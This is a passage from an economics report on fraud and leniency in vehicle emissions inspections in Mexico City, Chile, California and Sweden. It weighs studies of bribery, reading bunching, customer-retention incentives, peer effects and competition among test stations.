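She also offers a rough check on the model. The overall pass rate was 78.6 per cent, against 75.9 per cent at the low-cheating centres. If the cars of owners who bribed would otherwise have passed at the lower rate, the share who bribed is (78.6 − 75.9) ÷ (100 − 75.9), or about 11 per cent. This is the formula from the previous section, with the low-cheating centres as the independent tester. But the assumption is doubtful, because owners of dirty cars have the most to gain from a bribe. If the bribers' cars had only a 30 per cent chance of passing honestly, bribes from fewer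 than 4 per cent of owners would produce the same gap. The full model allows for differences between cars, so its estimate deserves more weight.

### What ending bribery would achieve

Few owners in Mexico City seem to have fixed their cars after failing a test, though one would expect an honest test to push them to. Four-fifths of retests happened on the day of the failure, which left little time for a repair, and Oliva estimates that no more than 2 per cent of the cars that came back had been to a mechanic.

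In her simulations, when bribes are so expensive that nobody pays them, only another 0.4 per cent of owners have their cars serviced. The rest mostly retake the test and hope to pass, since every second test is free. She therefore simulated a broader reform that charges for every test, raises the minimum fine to 1,800 pesos ($167) and raises the bribe to 700 pesos ($65).

The table applies her figures to the car with a 30 per cent chance of passing. It counts $12 of the owner's time for each attempt. She assumes that a service costs 400 pesos ($37) per half-year and raises the chance of passing to 90 per cent. The table leaves out the small saving on fuel.

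| What the owner does | Average attempts | Cost in 2003 | Cost under the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes at the first attempt | 1 | $48 | $93 |
| Misses the deadline | 0 | $48 | $102 |
| Tries honestly once, then bribes | 1.7 | $50 | $93 |
| Has the car serviced, then tests honestly | 1.1 | $67 | $68 |
| Tests honestly until the car passes | 3.3 | $71 | $93 |

Servicing the car was far from the cheapest choice under the 2003 rules, but the reform makes it the cheapest by a wide margin. The parts of the reform depend on each other. If the ministry had charged for every retest but left the bribe at $20, honest testing would have become more expensive and bribery more attractive.

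Even so, only about 4 per cent of owners of these older cars have them serviced under the reform, because most cars have a good enough chance of passing without it. The 2012 version estimates that this servicing cuts pollution by 1,443 tons a year, worth $1.5 million in reduced mortality. Owners pay an extra $3.7 million. Oliva concluded that making owners pass a test twice a year is not a cost-effective way to reduce emissions.

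The published version reports a much larger cut in emissions, 3,708 tons, and still describes the cost to owners as high. If the health benefit grew in proportion, it would be nearly $4 million, about the same as the earlier estimate of the cost. The benefit may not have grown that much, because most of it comes from reducing nitrogen oxides and the mix of pollutants may have changed.

The earlier comparison has other weaknesses. About $2.2 million of the $3.7 million is fees that owners would pay to test centres, which are a loss to society only to the extent that they cover the real cost of running more tests. But in the study's conclusion, the $3.7 million is a cost per six-month cycle, while the pollution figures are annual, so the yearly cost may be twice as high. The benefits include fewer deaths but not less illness. The simulation also compares a strict programme with a corrupt one,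 rather than with no testing, so it can't show whether testing in Mexico City is worthwhile at all.

### Readings just under the limit

A station can also cheat by lowering the dirty car's own reading until it passes. The reading doesn't need to be far below the limit, and a very low figure for an old car might look odd. If enough stations do this, there will be unusually many readings just under the limit and unusually few just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

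Von Dessauer (2020), in *Behind the Mist of Corruption*, looked for faked readings in Chilean test records for two popular 1998 models, the Hyundai Accent and the Suzuki Esteem. Chile sets its limits by weight, and both models fall in the same class, so they faced the same nitric oxide limit, which was 1,429 ppm in 2014. Of the 1,343 cars in the sample, 275 had readings in the last 50 ppm below the limit, and one had a reading in the first 50 ppm above it. Eighty-five cars had readings of 1,427, 1,428 or 1,429 ppm, while none had readings of 1,430, 1,431 or 1,432 ppm.

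An ordinary fleet of cars would not produce such a sharp break in the readings, and a formal test for a break in the distribution strongly rejects chance as the explanation. The cluster of readings also moved when the government tightened the limit. Between 2011 and 2018, as the limit fell from 1,504 to 1,186 ppm, the average reading for these two models fell from 987 to 631 ppm, even though the cars were seven years older. Owners may have scrapped some of the dirtiest cars, but ageing cars should not get a third cleaner.

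To estimate the number of faked readings, von Dessauer fitted a smooth curve to the rest of the distribution. The curve implied that fewer than 20 cars belonged in the band just under the limit. Counting 20 readings in the band as genuine leaves 255 suspect ones. Stations recorded failures for another 106 cars, or 7.9 per cent of the sample. By this estimate, 361 cars, or 27 per cent, should have failed, and stations passed about 70 per cent of them.

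That is far more leniency than any of the American estimates, and the figure is right only if every car in the excess passed by cheating. Von Dessauer rules out one innocent explanation, that the database fills in the limit wherever a reading is missing, because the readings in the band take many different values. It is harder to rule out that the testing machine ends the test as soon as a falling reading drops below the limit, and records that reading. Passes would then pile up just under the limit even at an honest station. A regulator who finds bunching should check the machine's software for such a rule before accusing anyone.

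Some of the other evidence does support the fraud explanation. Cars in the band were less likely than others to fail the rest of the inspection, as one would expect if their owners had paid to pass the whole inspection. Cars in the band one year were also more likely to be there the next, but this would also be true of honestly tested cars whose emissions are always close to the limit. Bunching was much weaker for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons.

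If the suspects did cheat, von Dessauer calculates that the cars allowed to stay on the road emitted 17.3 per cent more nitric oxide than the records showed. Extending this to all older cars in Santiago gives a social cost of at least $37 million a year. Extrapolating from two car models to a whole city's old cars is a big step, so I trust the cliff itself much more than the cost.

Barahona and colleagues note that many Chilean readings also cluster close to zero. Readings that low could come from a very clean donor car or from a probe sampling mostly fresh air.

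### What both methods miss

The two methods detect different frauds. A donor car usually gives a reading well below the limit, so it causes no bunching. A doctored reading still comes from the dirty car, so it does not resemble the previous car's reading. A regulator who runs only one of these tests may clear a station that cheats the other way.

Both methods miss some cheating. An inspector who diverts part of the exhaust can bring a reading comfortably below the limit without matching any other reading from the lane. A technician who passes a broken exhaust pipe in the visual check leaves no trace in the gas readings. Neither method can detect a marginal car that passes on its fourth honest run if the machine reports only the last run. A station that cheats rarely may also produce too few suspicious records to distinguish from chance.

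Neither method proves a case against a particular owner. In the Chilean data, about 20 of the 275 cars just under the limit probably had genuine readings, and the nitric oxide readings don't show which ones. A matching pair in Mexico City is stronger evidence, but two similar cars will sometimes match by chance. The results are more useful for choosing which stations to investigate.

Once technicians know that the ministry compares consecutive readings, they can evade the check by testing an honest customer's car between the donor's and the briber's. The ministry could respond by comparing each reading with the last ten in the lane and with those in neighbouring lanes, but this would produce more accidental matches. Bunching is even easier to avoid, since the inspector only has to aim for a lower and less regular figure. Both methods will therefore work best on records that stations produced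 before they knew anyone would check them.

Both also need exhaust readings, which a plug-in test of a newer car does not produce. Fraud in onboard diagnostic tests leaves different traces, in the data that the car's computer sends.

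## What failing a customer costs an inspector

A bribe pays the technician on the spot. A station can profit from leniency even without a bribe, because an owner whose car passes is more likely to come back.

Hubbard measured this incentive in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, using a sample of 7,519 vehicles inspected at 29 firms in northern Fresno, California, from late August to mid-November 1992. The firms were in a commercial corridor about three miles long and one mile wide, and each had a rival within half a mile. Thirteen were new car dealers, eight were independent garages, seven were service stations and one was a tune-up shop. None offered a "pass or don't pay" deal, which would have attracted the regulators' attention.

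California required an inspection every two years, so Hubbard looked for the same vehicles in the state's records for autumn 1990 and found 2,704. A sale triggers its own inspection and restarts the two-year cycle, so nearly all the matched cars still had the same owner. In 1990, 1,286 of the matched cars had gone to one of the 29 firms. Among owners whose cars had passed, 71.7 per cent chose the same firm in 1992, compared with 55.9 per cent of the 177 whose cars had failed.

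### How owners choose a station

Those raw figures take no account of prices or of the type of station. Hubbard therefore fitted a model in which each owner weighs personal taste against the expected cost of getting a pass:

expected cost of a pass = inspection price + expected repair cost + time and travel

The repair cost includes retest fees and lost time, and it is zero if the car passes. Owners can't know it in advance. Hubbard modeled it as depending on the type of station, any warranty, the station's failure rate across all its customers, and whether this owner's car had passed or failed there last time. Comparing each factor's effect on the choice of station with the effect of price gives that factor a dollar value. A past failure deterred owners from a station as much as a $22.42 price increase would have, when the average inspection cost about $29.

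According to the model, an owner had a 70 per cent chance of returning to a station that had passed the car and a 54 per cent chance of returning to one that had failed it. Hubbard's finding that owners are 30 per cent more likely to return after a pass comes from the ratio of these two figures. The true return rates were lower, because the sample leaves out anyone who went to a station outside the cluster in 1992. If many owners went outside the cluster because their cars had failed, the real effect is larger than 30 per cent.

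### One more failure a month

Failing a customer loses the station little revenue from the owner's next inspection. It lowers the chance of a $29 sale two years later by 16 percentage points, an expected loss of about $5. A loyal customer may also buy servicing and repairs in the meantime, but Hubbard's data don't cover those.

Hubbard's much larger estimates come from a different pattern, in which stations that failed a larger share of their customers attracted fewer customers, after allowing for price and the other factors in the model. At independent garages, demand fell roughly in proportion to any rise in the failure rate. If such a garage tests 100 cars a month and fails 20, one more failure raises its failure rate by one-twentieth, from 20 to 21 per cent, and the garage would eventually lose about five inspections a month.

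| Type of station | Inspections lost per month | Estimated profit per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Independent garages | 5.6 | $8.95 |
| Service stations | 2.4 | $19.67 |
| New car dealers | 1.7 | $27.67 |
| Tune-up shop | 1.1 | $43.18 |

In the long run, failing one more vehicle a month costs the 29 firms an average of $97.69 each in monthly inspection revenue and $46.71 in monthly profit.

Hubbard's method gives the same profit figure for every firm. The model implies that owners dislike a one-point rise in a station's failure rate about as much as a 47-cent rise in its price. A station with 100 customers could therefore offset one extra failure by cutting its price by 47 cents for everyone, which would cost about $47. If the station already charges its most profitable price, losing the customers driven away by the extra failure costs it the same amount.

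That assumption about prices doesn't hold everywhere. The tune-up shop did a quarter of the inspections in the sample and charged $19.95 per inspection, yet its profit in the model is $43.18 on each one.

The revenue figure doesn't need the assumption, but it depends on a comparison of only 29 firms. Stations with low failure rates may have been popular for some other reason, such as free retests. When Hubbard tried to allow for unrecorded differences of this kind, the estimated effect of the failure rate was similar in size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In a more detailed version of the model, service stations with *higher* failure rates attracted more customers. The effect of an owner's previous result remained after the same check, so the 30 per cent figure is more reliable than either dollar figure.

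### Why one result matters so much

Hubbard gives two reasons for the strong reaction. Switching is easy, with a rival station half a mile away, and owners believe stations differ greatly in how helpful they are, so they learn a lot about a station from a single result.

In a related working paper, Hubbard found that owners' behaviour fitted a simple model of learning. In this model, owners start out thinking that a station's chance of failing them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 per cent, then update that belief using two random results from each station.

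A single result changes such a belief considerably. The owner's initial estimate is 30 per cent, the middle of the range. One failure raises it to 40 per cent, and one pass lowers it to about 26 per cent. If the owner is instead sure that every station's figure lies between 20 and 40 per cent, the initial estimate is still 30 per cent, but a failure raises it only to 31 and a pass barely lowers it. This owner would have little reason to try another station. Hubbard likewise expects the pressure on experts to be weaker in medicine, because changing doctors is difficult and patients are less sceptical of them.

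Owners in Fresno could not look up a station's failure rate, partly because regulators had kept the figures from being published. They may have heard about other people's results, but people who had moved to the county within the previous two years seemed to respond to failure rates about as strongly as longer-term residents. Hubbard suggests that this is because news of results spreads quickly. Both groups may also have been responding to something they could see for themselves, such as an offer of free retests.

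### Other reasons to leave after a failure

Owners also learn from a failure that their car is more likely to fail in the future. Of the cars that failed in 1990, 41.8 per cent failed again in 1992, while 16 per cent of the cars that passed in 1990 failed in 1992. Among cars of the same age and make, the gap was still 12 to 14 percentage points. An owner who discovers that a car has high emissions might want a different kind of station, perhaps one with cheaper repairs.

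If that were why owners left, those who switched after a failure should have chosen different stations from those who switched after a pass. Hubbard found no significant difference between the two groups' choices. But only about one in six of the matched Fresno cars had failed in 1990, so the comparison could have missed a small difference.

Another possibility is that people who move often also drive dirtier cars. In that case, failures and switching would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Hubbard checked this and found that newcomers to the county had cars no more likely to fail than similar cars owned by longer-term residents.

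Hubbard also considered whether owners and stations were punishing each other. Owners plainly did not follow the simplest version, in which they always return after a pass and never after a failure. The results also don't fit a version in which stations treat returning customers badly after failing them, and owners stay away because they expect it. Cars that went back to the same station were nearly 6 percentage points less likely to fail than similar cars tested elsewhere, and the benefit was no smaller for cars that had failed before.

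These tests don't rule out annoyance as a reason for leaving. An owner may leave because the repair was expensive or badly done, without concluding anything about how strict the station is, but the station still loses the customer.

### Why garages don't fail more cars

Private stations failed only about 20 per cent of cars, half the officials' rate, even though a garage that does repairs has a reason to fail them. More than 90 per cent of the cars that failed in California were retested at the same firm, usually on the same day, so the garage that found the fault was well placed to sell the repair.

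Part of the answer is that repair work was worth less than it might seem, because in 1992 an owner could get a waiver if the necessary repairs cost more than a set limit, which ranged from $50 to $350 depending on the model year. Hubbard judges that the $46.71 a firm loses from an extra failure is within the range of what it would earn by repairing the car. A garage weighing future custom against repair income would help cars pass until helping one more lost it more in repairs than it gained in custom. This would explain why stations were lenient but still failed one car in five. The risk of a covert audit also limited their leniency, and Hubbard thinks that very few cars would fail if regulators stopped trying to make inspectors fail them.

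Faking a failure is also harder than faking a pass. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, point out that an inspector would have to introduce contaminants to make a clean car fail its tailpipe test. An inspector can invent faults more easily in the visual safety inspection. They think a station that mostly serves drivers passing through might be tempted to invent faults, since it has few repeat customers to lose.

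Hubbard found no leniency when new car dealers inspected late-model cars, which fits this account well. Federal law required manufacturers to cover emissions repairs for five years or 50,000 miles. A dealer who failed a car under warranty could still do the repairs, and the owner had no repair bill to avoid and so no reason to reward leniency.

### Chain stores and larger workshops

Some firms are more lenient with their customers than others. Hubbard's 1998 study compared similar cars at different kinds of Californian station. Chains such as Sears and Pep Boys failed far more of these cars than independent garages and service stations did. Cars were also more likely to fail at firms with more inspectors. Both differences appeared in the exhaust test and in the check under the bonnet.

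Hubbard's explanation is that inspectors have less reason to be lenient when they share the benefit with colleagues, even if the firm as a whole would gain. A mechanic who owns a one-person garage keeps all the profit when a grateful customer returns. If eight inspectors share the customers equally, an inspector who does a customer a favour has only a one-in-eight chance of getting that customer next time, but still risks getting caught.

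The other services a firm sells can also affect how strictly it tests. In *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, Pierce and Toffel (2013) analysed millions of emissions tests from one US state and found that certain combinations of services and forms of governance were associated with stricter testing. They point to reputation, customer loyalty, how much a government penalty would hurt the firm, and how closely the firm standardises and monitors its own work as explanations. If they are right, a chain has reason to monitor its branches, because a scandal at one could drive customers away from the others.

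Similar patterns appear outside vehicle testing. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, by Short and Toffel, reviews studies of financial auditors, factory inspectors and other private monitors. These monitors tended to be more lenient towards long-standing clients and clients they could sell something else to. A neighbourhood garage often has long-standing customers and other services to sell them. The number of rivals also matters, as Bennett and colleagues found in New York.

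### Inspectors who change employers

Differences between firms could arise because lenient people go to work for lenient firms. To separate the inspector's effect from the station's, Pierce and Snyder followed inspectors who worked at more than one station. They used over three million tests from 2003 and 2004 in a large northern state where every inspector had an identification number. Of 14,766 inspectors, 1,104 had worked at two or more stations and done enough tests at each to be included. These inspectors carried out about 868,000 inspections.

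Pierce and Snyder looked at whether inspectors' pass rates changed when they moved to another station. They estimated how likely each station was to pass a given car using only tests by the inspector's colleagues, and adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage, the month and the area. If colleagues at the new station passed 10 percentage points more of their cars than colleagues at the old one, the inspector's own pass rate rose by about 2 points.

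The new station influenced inspectors about as much in their first month there as at other times. Pierce and Snyder take this quick change as a sign that the firm was changing what inspectors did rather than what they believed, though they can't say whether the firm did this through pay, orders or pressure from colleagues.

The share of leniency that comes from the workplace rather than the person could be higher or lower than the estimated fifth. On an average day, a station in the sample had only 1.6 inspectors at work, so its leniency is hard to measure from colleagues alone, and a noisy measure makes the workplace look less important than it is. But inspectors also chose when to move and where to go. Someone who had already decided to be more lenient may have looked for a station where that was normal, which would make the workplace look more important than it is.

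Pierce and Snyder also tested whether stations really differ by simulating the random assignment of cars to stations and comparing the resulting pass rates with the real ones. The real pass rates were more spread out than the random ones in all 25 runs of the simulation. They report too that a third of the real stations lay more than one standard deviation from the centre of the random distribution, but this is weaker evidence, because about a third of any bell-shaped distribution lies that far from its centre.

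The influence of the workplace varied with the size of the station and with the inspector's workload:

| | Rise in an inspector's pass rate after moving to a station 10 points more lenient |
|---|---|
| Station with up to 1,000 tests over two years | 1.2 points |
| Station with more than 1,000 tests | 4.0 points |
| Inspector with up to 1,000 tests over two years | 3.6 points |
| Inspector with more than 1,000 tests | 1.0 point |

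Chains also seemed to influence their inspectors about twice as strongly as single-site firms, but that difference was not statistically significant.

A large station's stronger influence can pull newcomers towards strictness or leniency, depending on how strict the station is. The large stations in this state were not stricter. After allowing for the leniency of their colleagues, inspectors passed about 1 percentage point more of their cars at large stations and about 1 percentage point fewer at chains.

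The result for chains agrees with Hubbard's, but the result for large stations seems to contradict it. Hubbard measured a station's size by its number of inspectors, whereas Pierce and Snyder used its number of tests, and a station may do many tests because it is known for passing cars.

Leniency also seems to help inspectors keep their jobs. Pierce and Snyder (2015), in *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover*, used more than six million tests from 2001 to 2004 to study how long inspectors stayed with a firm. Inspectors stayed longer when their own results suggested fraud, and also when their firm's results did. Lenient firms may have had more business and therefore steadier work. Inspectors may also prefer a job where they don't have to argue with angry customers. Either effect would increase the share of lenient inspectors in the trade over time.

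### Favours for owners of ordinary cars

Some inspectors may help customers out of sympathy. Gino and Pierce (2010), in *Robin Hood Under the Hood*, tested whether inspectors treat owners of ordinary cars better than owners of luxury cars. According to the World Bank's *Robin Hood and bureaucratic malfeasance*, Gino and Pierce studied 249 inspectors who had each done more than 3,500 tests between 2001 and 2004. They sorted the cars by make but counted every car over ten years old as ordinary, since owning an old BMW is little evidence of wealth. They then looked for inspectors with unusually high pass rates for one group.

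By Gino and Pierce's strictest standard, 18 of the 249 inspectors favoured ordinary cars and 9 favoured luxury cars. Inspectors who changed stations seemed to keep the same preference. In a laboratory study, students were also more willing to break the rules by lending a parking pass to a fellow student who drove an ordinary car than to one who drove a luxury car. Gino and Pierce attribute the pattern to empathy with people of similar means and envy of richer ones.

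The laboratory study supports that explanation, but a business motive could produce much the same pattern among inspectors. Owners of old cars gain the most from leniency, and all the old cars were in the ordinary group. Either way, only 7 per cent of the inspectors in the sample favoured ordinary cars, so such sympathy can't explain much of the leniency across the market.

Gino has since faced allegations of data fraud, and Gino's co-authors have reviewed their joint papers. In *Living #121*, a statement for that project, Pierce (2023) writes that Pierce alone carried out the emissions study and that Gino ran the laboratory one. Pierce reanalysed the laboratory data and found no sign of manipulation, and a committee of the journal's publisher agreed. The publisher handled the review because Pierce is the journal's editor-in-chief. Other researchers can't easily check the emissions half of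 the paper because its data are proprietary.

### Whom to license

At most of the Californian firms Hubbard studied, part of an inspector's pay depended on how much work they did. An authority could require licensed firms to pay inspectors a fixed wage, with no commission on tests or repairs. That should make an inspector's income depend less on satisfying customers. No study described here compares pay schemes directly, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The rule would not affect garages whose owners carry out the tests, and small operations are common. Stations had only one inspector at work on nearly half of the days in Pierce and Snyder's sample.

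The evidence gives some reason to prefer chains and firms with several inspectors. An authority that wants larger firms should measure an applicant's size by how many inspectors it employs, not how many cars it tests, because a high volume may result from leniency. It should also check large stations early. New staff adapt more to large stations than to small ones, so one lenient large station can affect many inspectors.

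An authority that licenses only stations overlooks the habits inspectors bring from their last job. If each inspector has a personal number that appears on every test, as in the northern state, the authority can look up the record of anyone a license applicant proposes to hire. Checking the record matters most for inspectors who have done thousands of tests, because their habits change least when they switch stations. The authority should not treat long service as evidence of honesty, because lenient inspectors tend to keep their jobs longer.

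## Barring inspectors from repair work

An authority can refuse to license any repair shops as inspectors, rather than look for trustworthy ones. A test-only station may not repair the vehicles it inspects, so it can't sell servicing to a customer grateful for a pass. Bennett and colleagues value that servicing, in New York, at thousands of dollars a year. The inspection itself brings in far less, about $29 every two years in Hubbard's Fresno sample. If stations give passes in return for future business, the ban removes most of what they stand to gain.

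Barring inspectors from repair work also removes a reason to be strict. A garage that fails a car can often sell the owner the repair, and in Hubbard's account this income partly offset Californian garages' interest in keeping customers happy. A test-only station earns at most a retest fee from failing a car. In principle, the ban could make inspectors either stricter or more lenient.

### Sweden opens its market

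Sweden has required periodic roadworthiness tests since 1965. The tests cover emissions as well as brakes, steering and other safety items, so Swedish pass rates are for the whole inspection. Until July 2010 a state-controlled company, Bilprovning, had a monopoly. Parliament then let accredited private firms compete with it. These firms set their own prices but may not do any business other than inspection. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021), parliament expected safety and environmental standards to stay high after the reform.

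The state also broke up its own company, selling 70 stations to one private firm in 2012 and passing 55 to another. New stations opened quickly, taking the total from 190 to 422 by August 2015.

Habte and Håkan Holm, who supervised Habte's thesis, used this growth to measure how rivals affect leniency. They had monthly pass rates for every station from July 2010 to August 2015, covering 22.5 million inspections. Based on the addresses of 458,405 car owners, the median owner travelled 14 kilometres to a station. They counted every station within twice that distance, 28 kilometres, as a rival, because two stations that close together draw on some of the same customers. Over the five years, the median station went from one rival to four.

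In a simple comparison of stations that allows for income and the age of cars and owners, having a third more rivals is associated with a 0.4 per cent higher pass rate. Habte and Holm think this estimate is too low. A car that fails has to come back for a paid retest, so firms have reason to open stations where cars are in bad condition. Rivals then cluster in places with low pass rates, which hides some of the leniency linked to competition.

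The first remedy is station fixed effects, which compare each station with itself at other times. For example, a station in a town of neglected cars might pass 65 per cent of them when it has two rivals and 66 per cent when it has four, while a station in a wealthy suburb has one rival throughout and passes 80 per cent. Comparing the two stations would suggest that rivals make inspectors stricter, but comparing the first station with itself suggests the opposite. By this method, having a third more rivals raises the pass rate by 0.8 per cent.

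Fixed effects remove whatever is permanent about a station and its surroundings, but not changes that happen as rivals arrive, such as a local decline in the condition of cars that attracts new stations. To address such changes, Habte and Holm used population as an instrument. They predicted each station's number of rivals from the size and density of the municipality's population, then related pass rates to the predicted number instead of the actual one. This discards any variation in the number of rivals that population doesn't explain. With this method, the estimate rises to 1.92 per cent.

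### Does population work only through competition?

The second method gives the right answer only if population affects pass rates solely through the number of stations, which is doubtful. Habte and Holm still compare each station with itself, so the method relies on population growth, and growing towns differ from shrinking ones in other ways too. Growing towns may attract people with better-kept cars, or gain repair garages where owners can have faults fixed before the test. The controls for income and the age of cars cover part of this, but not mileage or maintenance.

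Habte and Holm report that their two instruments, population and population density, pass a standard test of whether they give consistent answers. Passing is weak evidence that the instruments are valid, because a municipality's area hardly ever changes, so its density grows only when its population does. If one instrument biases the estimate, the other will probably bias it in the same direction.

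The 0.8 per cent figure doesn't depend on population, so it is safer to quote. Swedish stations failed 29 per cent of cars in 2010. At that rate, a 0.8 per cent higher pass rate means that stations pass about one in 50 of the cars they would otherwise have failed, and a 1.92 per cent higher pass rate means about one in 21. Habte and Holm's wording leaves open whether they mean percentage points. If they do, the shares are one in 36 and one in 15.

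A station with nothing else to sell may still be lenient because its manager has few other ways to attract customers. Prices vary little between a chain's stations, which suggests that head offices set them. The chains have not competed hard on price either. Tankesmedjan Tiden (2026), a Swedish think tank, finds that competition has put no clear long-term pressure on prices, even though the number of stations has more than doubled.

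The Swedish results show that pass rates still rise with competition when no inspector can sell repairs. They can't isolate the effect of the ban itself, because every station was subject to it throughout.

### Honest mistakes that suit the owner

Pass rates could also rise without any dishonesty. Inspectors make mistakes, and some stations err in the owner's favour more often than others. An owner with more stations nearby has a better chance of finding one of these stations. Economists have used the same idea to explain inflated bond ratings.

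Habte and Holm give two reasons for doubting that it explains their results. Inspecting a car is much simpler than rating a complex bond, so honest mistakes should be rarer. And a bond's issuer can collect several ratings and publish only the best, whereas a Swedish owner whose car fails has to deal with the fault.

Neither reason is decisive. The Phoenix retests showed that exhaust readings vary considerably for the same car. An owner who has heard which station is lenient can also go there first and have no failure to hide. In a separate study of how Swedish owners choose stations, Habte found that they prefer those with higher pass rates.

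The fixed effects provide a better answer. If a station keeps making the same kinds of mistakes after a rival opens nearby, its pass rate should change only if different cars start coming. That could happen if one station tended to overlook rust, another tended to overlook worn brakes, and owners knew this and chose accordingly. Both pass rates would then rise. But owners would need to know a great deal about each station, so leniency is the simpler explanation. The distinction matters for enforcement, because penalties can deter leniency but won't do much about honest mistakes, which call for better training and equipment.

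New stations don't seem to have been the main offenders, even though they might be expected to win customers with easy passes. Stations that predated the reform had a pass rate 0.84 percentage points higher than those that opened after it. This comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the cars tested. The new stations were in larger municipalities (about 113,000 people on average, against 70,000) and may have attracted owners who wanted to try somewhere else because their cars might fail. Still, the comparison gives an authority no reason to rely on established firms to keep standards up.

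### A supervisor with one member of staff

Sweden's state auditors called the Swedish Transport Agency's supervision of the market almost non-existent, whereas Habte and Holm describe the market as closely monitored. The agency had the equivalent of 5.5 full-time staff on this work in 2011 and one in 2020. It made 79 spot checks in 2012, 46 of them in person, and seven in 2018, one of them in person. The auditors' full report appears with the government's reply in Regeringen's *Riksrevisionens rapport om omregleringen av besiktningsmarknaden för fordon* (2021).

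A second agency, Swedac, accredits the stations and can withdraw their accreditation. It made about 178 supervisory visits a year but lacked the data it needed to choose which stations to visit. In late 2018 police stopped a bus that had passed its inspection the same day and found so many faults that they banned it from the road. Swedac asked the Transport Agency for the results of nearby stations, but the Transport Agency refused, citing confidentiality. Swedac also discovered that some firms had special teams to meet its inspectors at new stations, so in 2020 it introduced unannounced visits a few months after a station opened.

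The government accepted only part of the criticism. It replied that the law doesn't fix an amount of supervision, and that supervision should be judged by how well the inspection market works. That is reasonable, but an agency that makes one site visit a year can hardly know whether inspections are honest. According to the Transport Agency's market report, *Rapport om fordonsbesiktningsmarknaden 2021*, Dekra lost its right to inspect that year because of deficiencies that Swedac found. Dekra had carried out about a tenth of Sweden's inspections in 2019. Police were also investigating several cases of irregular inspections, one of which had led to a prosecution.

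Supervision seems to have declined mostly after the years Habte and Holm studied, or towards the end of them. The effect of competition therefore can't be explained simply by a lapse in supervision, although nobody knows how large the effect would have been under very strict supervision.

### Mexico City's test-only centres

During the 1990s, after widespread evasion, Mexico City moved its inspections into private test-only centres. In the World Bank's *Emission Control*, Kojima and Bacon (2001) called the programme one of the most successful in a developing country. They said it "now operates well" through high-volume centres and recommended it as a model for other cities.

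Evidence of bribery appeared the next year, when newspaper reporters bought passes at six of seven centres. Oliva's analysis flagged 63 of the 80 centres in the 2003 records. Cheating may have spread very fast after Kojima and Bacon wrote, but it seems likelier that it was already common and they missed it, since a donor car produces a genuine-looking certificate from an approved machine. Oliva's records start too late to settle the matter. The problem lasted until at least June 2016, when the federal government announced new rules against corruption at the centres, as *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016) reported. Three months earlier, the area had had its first air quality alert in 13 years.

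A ban on repair work blocks only one way of paying for a pass. In Mexico City, motorists paid bribes in cash to the technician, and not necessarily to the firm, so restricting what the firm could sell did little to discourage bribery.

### California's two kinds of station

California offers the most direct test of the ban, because it has both stations that can do repairs and stations that can only test. When Hubbard collected data there in 1992, stations could do repairs. Under the California Health and Safety Code (2009), the state was to have the capacity by January 1995 to test 15 per cent of the vehicles due for inspection each year at test-only stations. The state sent the cars it thought most likely to fail to these stations, and other owners could also use them.

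*Smog Check Station Performance Analysis* (Klausmeier, Kishan and colleagues, 2000), written for the Bureau of Automotive Repair, compared test-only and test-and-repair stations using roadside tests from February 1997 to October 1999. It first examined cars that exceeded the limits at the roadside and then went to a station for inspection. Test-only stations failed 42 to 58 per cent of these cars, depending on the cars' age, and test-and-repair stations failed 23 to 30 per cent. Even an honest station would have passed some of these cars, because some owners had repairs done in between and the stations' limits for nitrogen oxides were looser than those at the roadside, but this was true for both kinds of station.

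They also compared cars stopped before their inspection with cars stopped after it. The table gives the results for models from 1980 to 1986. Klausmeier and colleagues thought these models gave the fairest comparison because cars of that age had high emissions as a group, so it mattered little that the state sent some of them to test-only stations.

| Roadside result, 1980–1986 models | Test-only: before inspection | Test-only: after | Test-and-repair: before inspection | Test-and-repair: after |
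|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share failing | 47.5% | 31.4% | 44.2% | 38.2% |
| Average hydrocarbons (ppm) | 114 | 72 | 112 | 98 |
| Average nitrogen oxides (ppm) | 800 | 641 | 776 | 751 |

Hydrocarbons were 37 per cent lower after inspection at the test-only stations and 12 per cent lower at the others. The before and after figures come from different cars, so owners' choice of station could explain part of the gap. About half of the test-only stations' customers came without being told to. Owners hoping for a favour would probably have gone to a lenient garage instead, leaving the test-only stations with owners who were more willing to pay for repairs.

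Better repairs may explain another part. Among cars that failed and later passed, those certified by test-only stations averaged 80 ppm of hydrocarbons at the roadside, compared with 114 ppm for those certified by test-and-repair stations. A mechanic has more reason to fix a car properly if another firm will check the work. Better repairs would be a benefit of the ban even if test-only inspectors were no more honest than other inspectors.

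The regulators had counted on these benefits. Their clean-air plan assumed that the state would send 40 per cent of vehicles, those most likely to fail, to test-only stations, but it sent 15 per cent. Wenzel and Brown report that the whole programme achieved only 60 per cent of the promised emission reductions, and that the California Air Resources Board gave the smaller number of cars sent to test-only stations as one of several reasons for the shortfall.

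Test-and-repair stations differed more from one another than they did, on average, from test-only stations. Klausmeier and colleagues ranked stations by how many cars they failed compared with the number expected for cars of that type. Among 1980–1986 models, cars from the top quarter of test-and-repair stations averaged 72 ppm of hydrocarbons after inspection, close to the 67 ppm for test-only stations. Cars from the bottom quarter averaged 108 ppm. A regulator could therefore use garages' records to find some that did about as well as test-only stations, without barring any from repair work.

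California later moved in that direction, and by 2010 test-only stations did about 60 per cent of inspections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2010). In roadside checks a few years earlier, 19 per cent of 1976–1995 models had failed within a year of passing at a station. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Widespread fraud’ in California’s smog test program* quotes an official who saw this as proof of fraud and a testers' representative who replied that an old car can drift above and below the limit. The objection is reasonable, and the published results don't separate test-only stations from those that also do repairs. The legislature still decided that test-only status was not enough. The California Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2010) explains that the new law required test-only stations and an approved class of repair station to meet performance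 standards before certifying the high emitters that the state sends them.

Recent figures give no sign that test-only stations are still much stricter. The Bureau of Automotive Repair publishes totals for STAR stations, which meet its performance standards. In 2025, test-only and repair stations in this group each issued about 88 certificates for every 100 first tests of cars the state had sent them. When owners could choose freely between the two, about two-thirds went to a test-only station, which would be unlikely if these stations were known for failing cars. The totals don't adjust for the age of the cars, so they are only weak evidence. The performance standards may also have made the repair stations as strict as the test-only ones.

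### Failing sound cars for the retest fee

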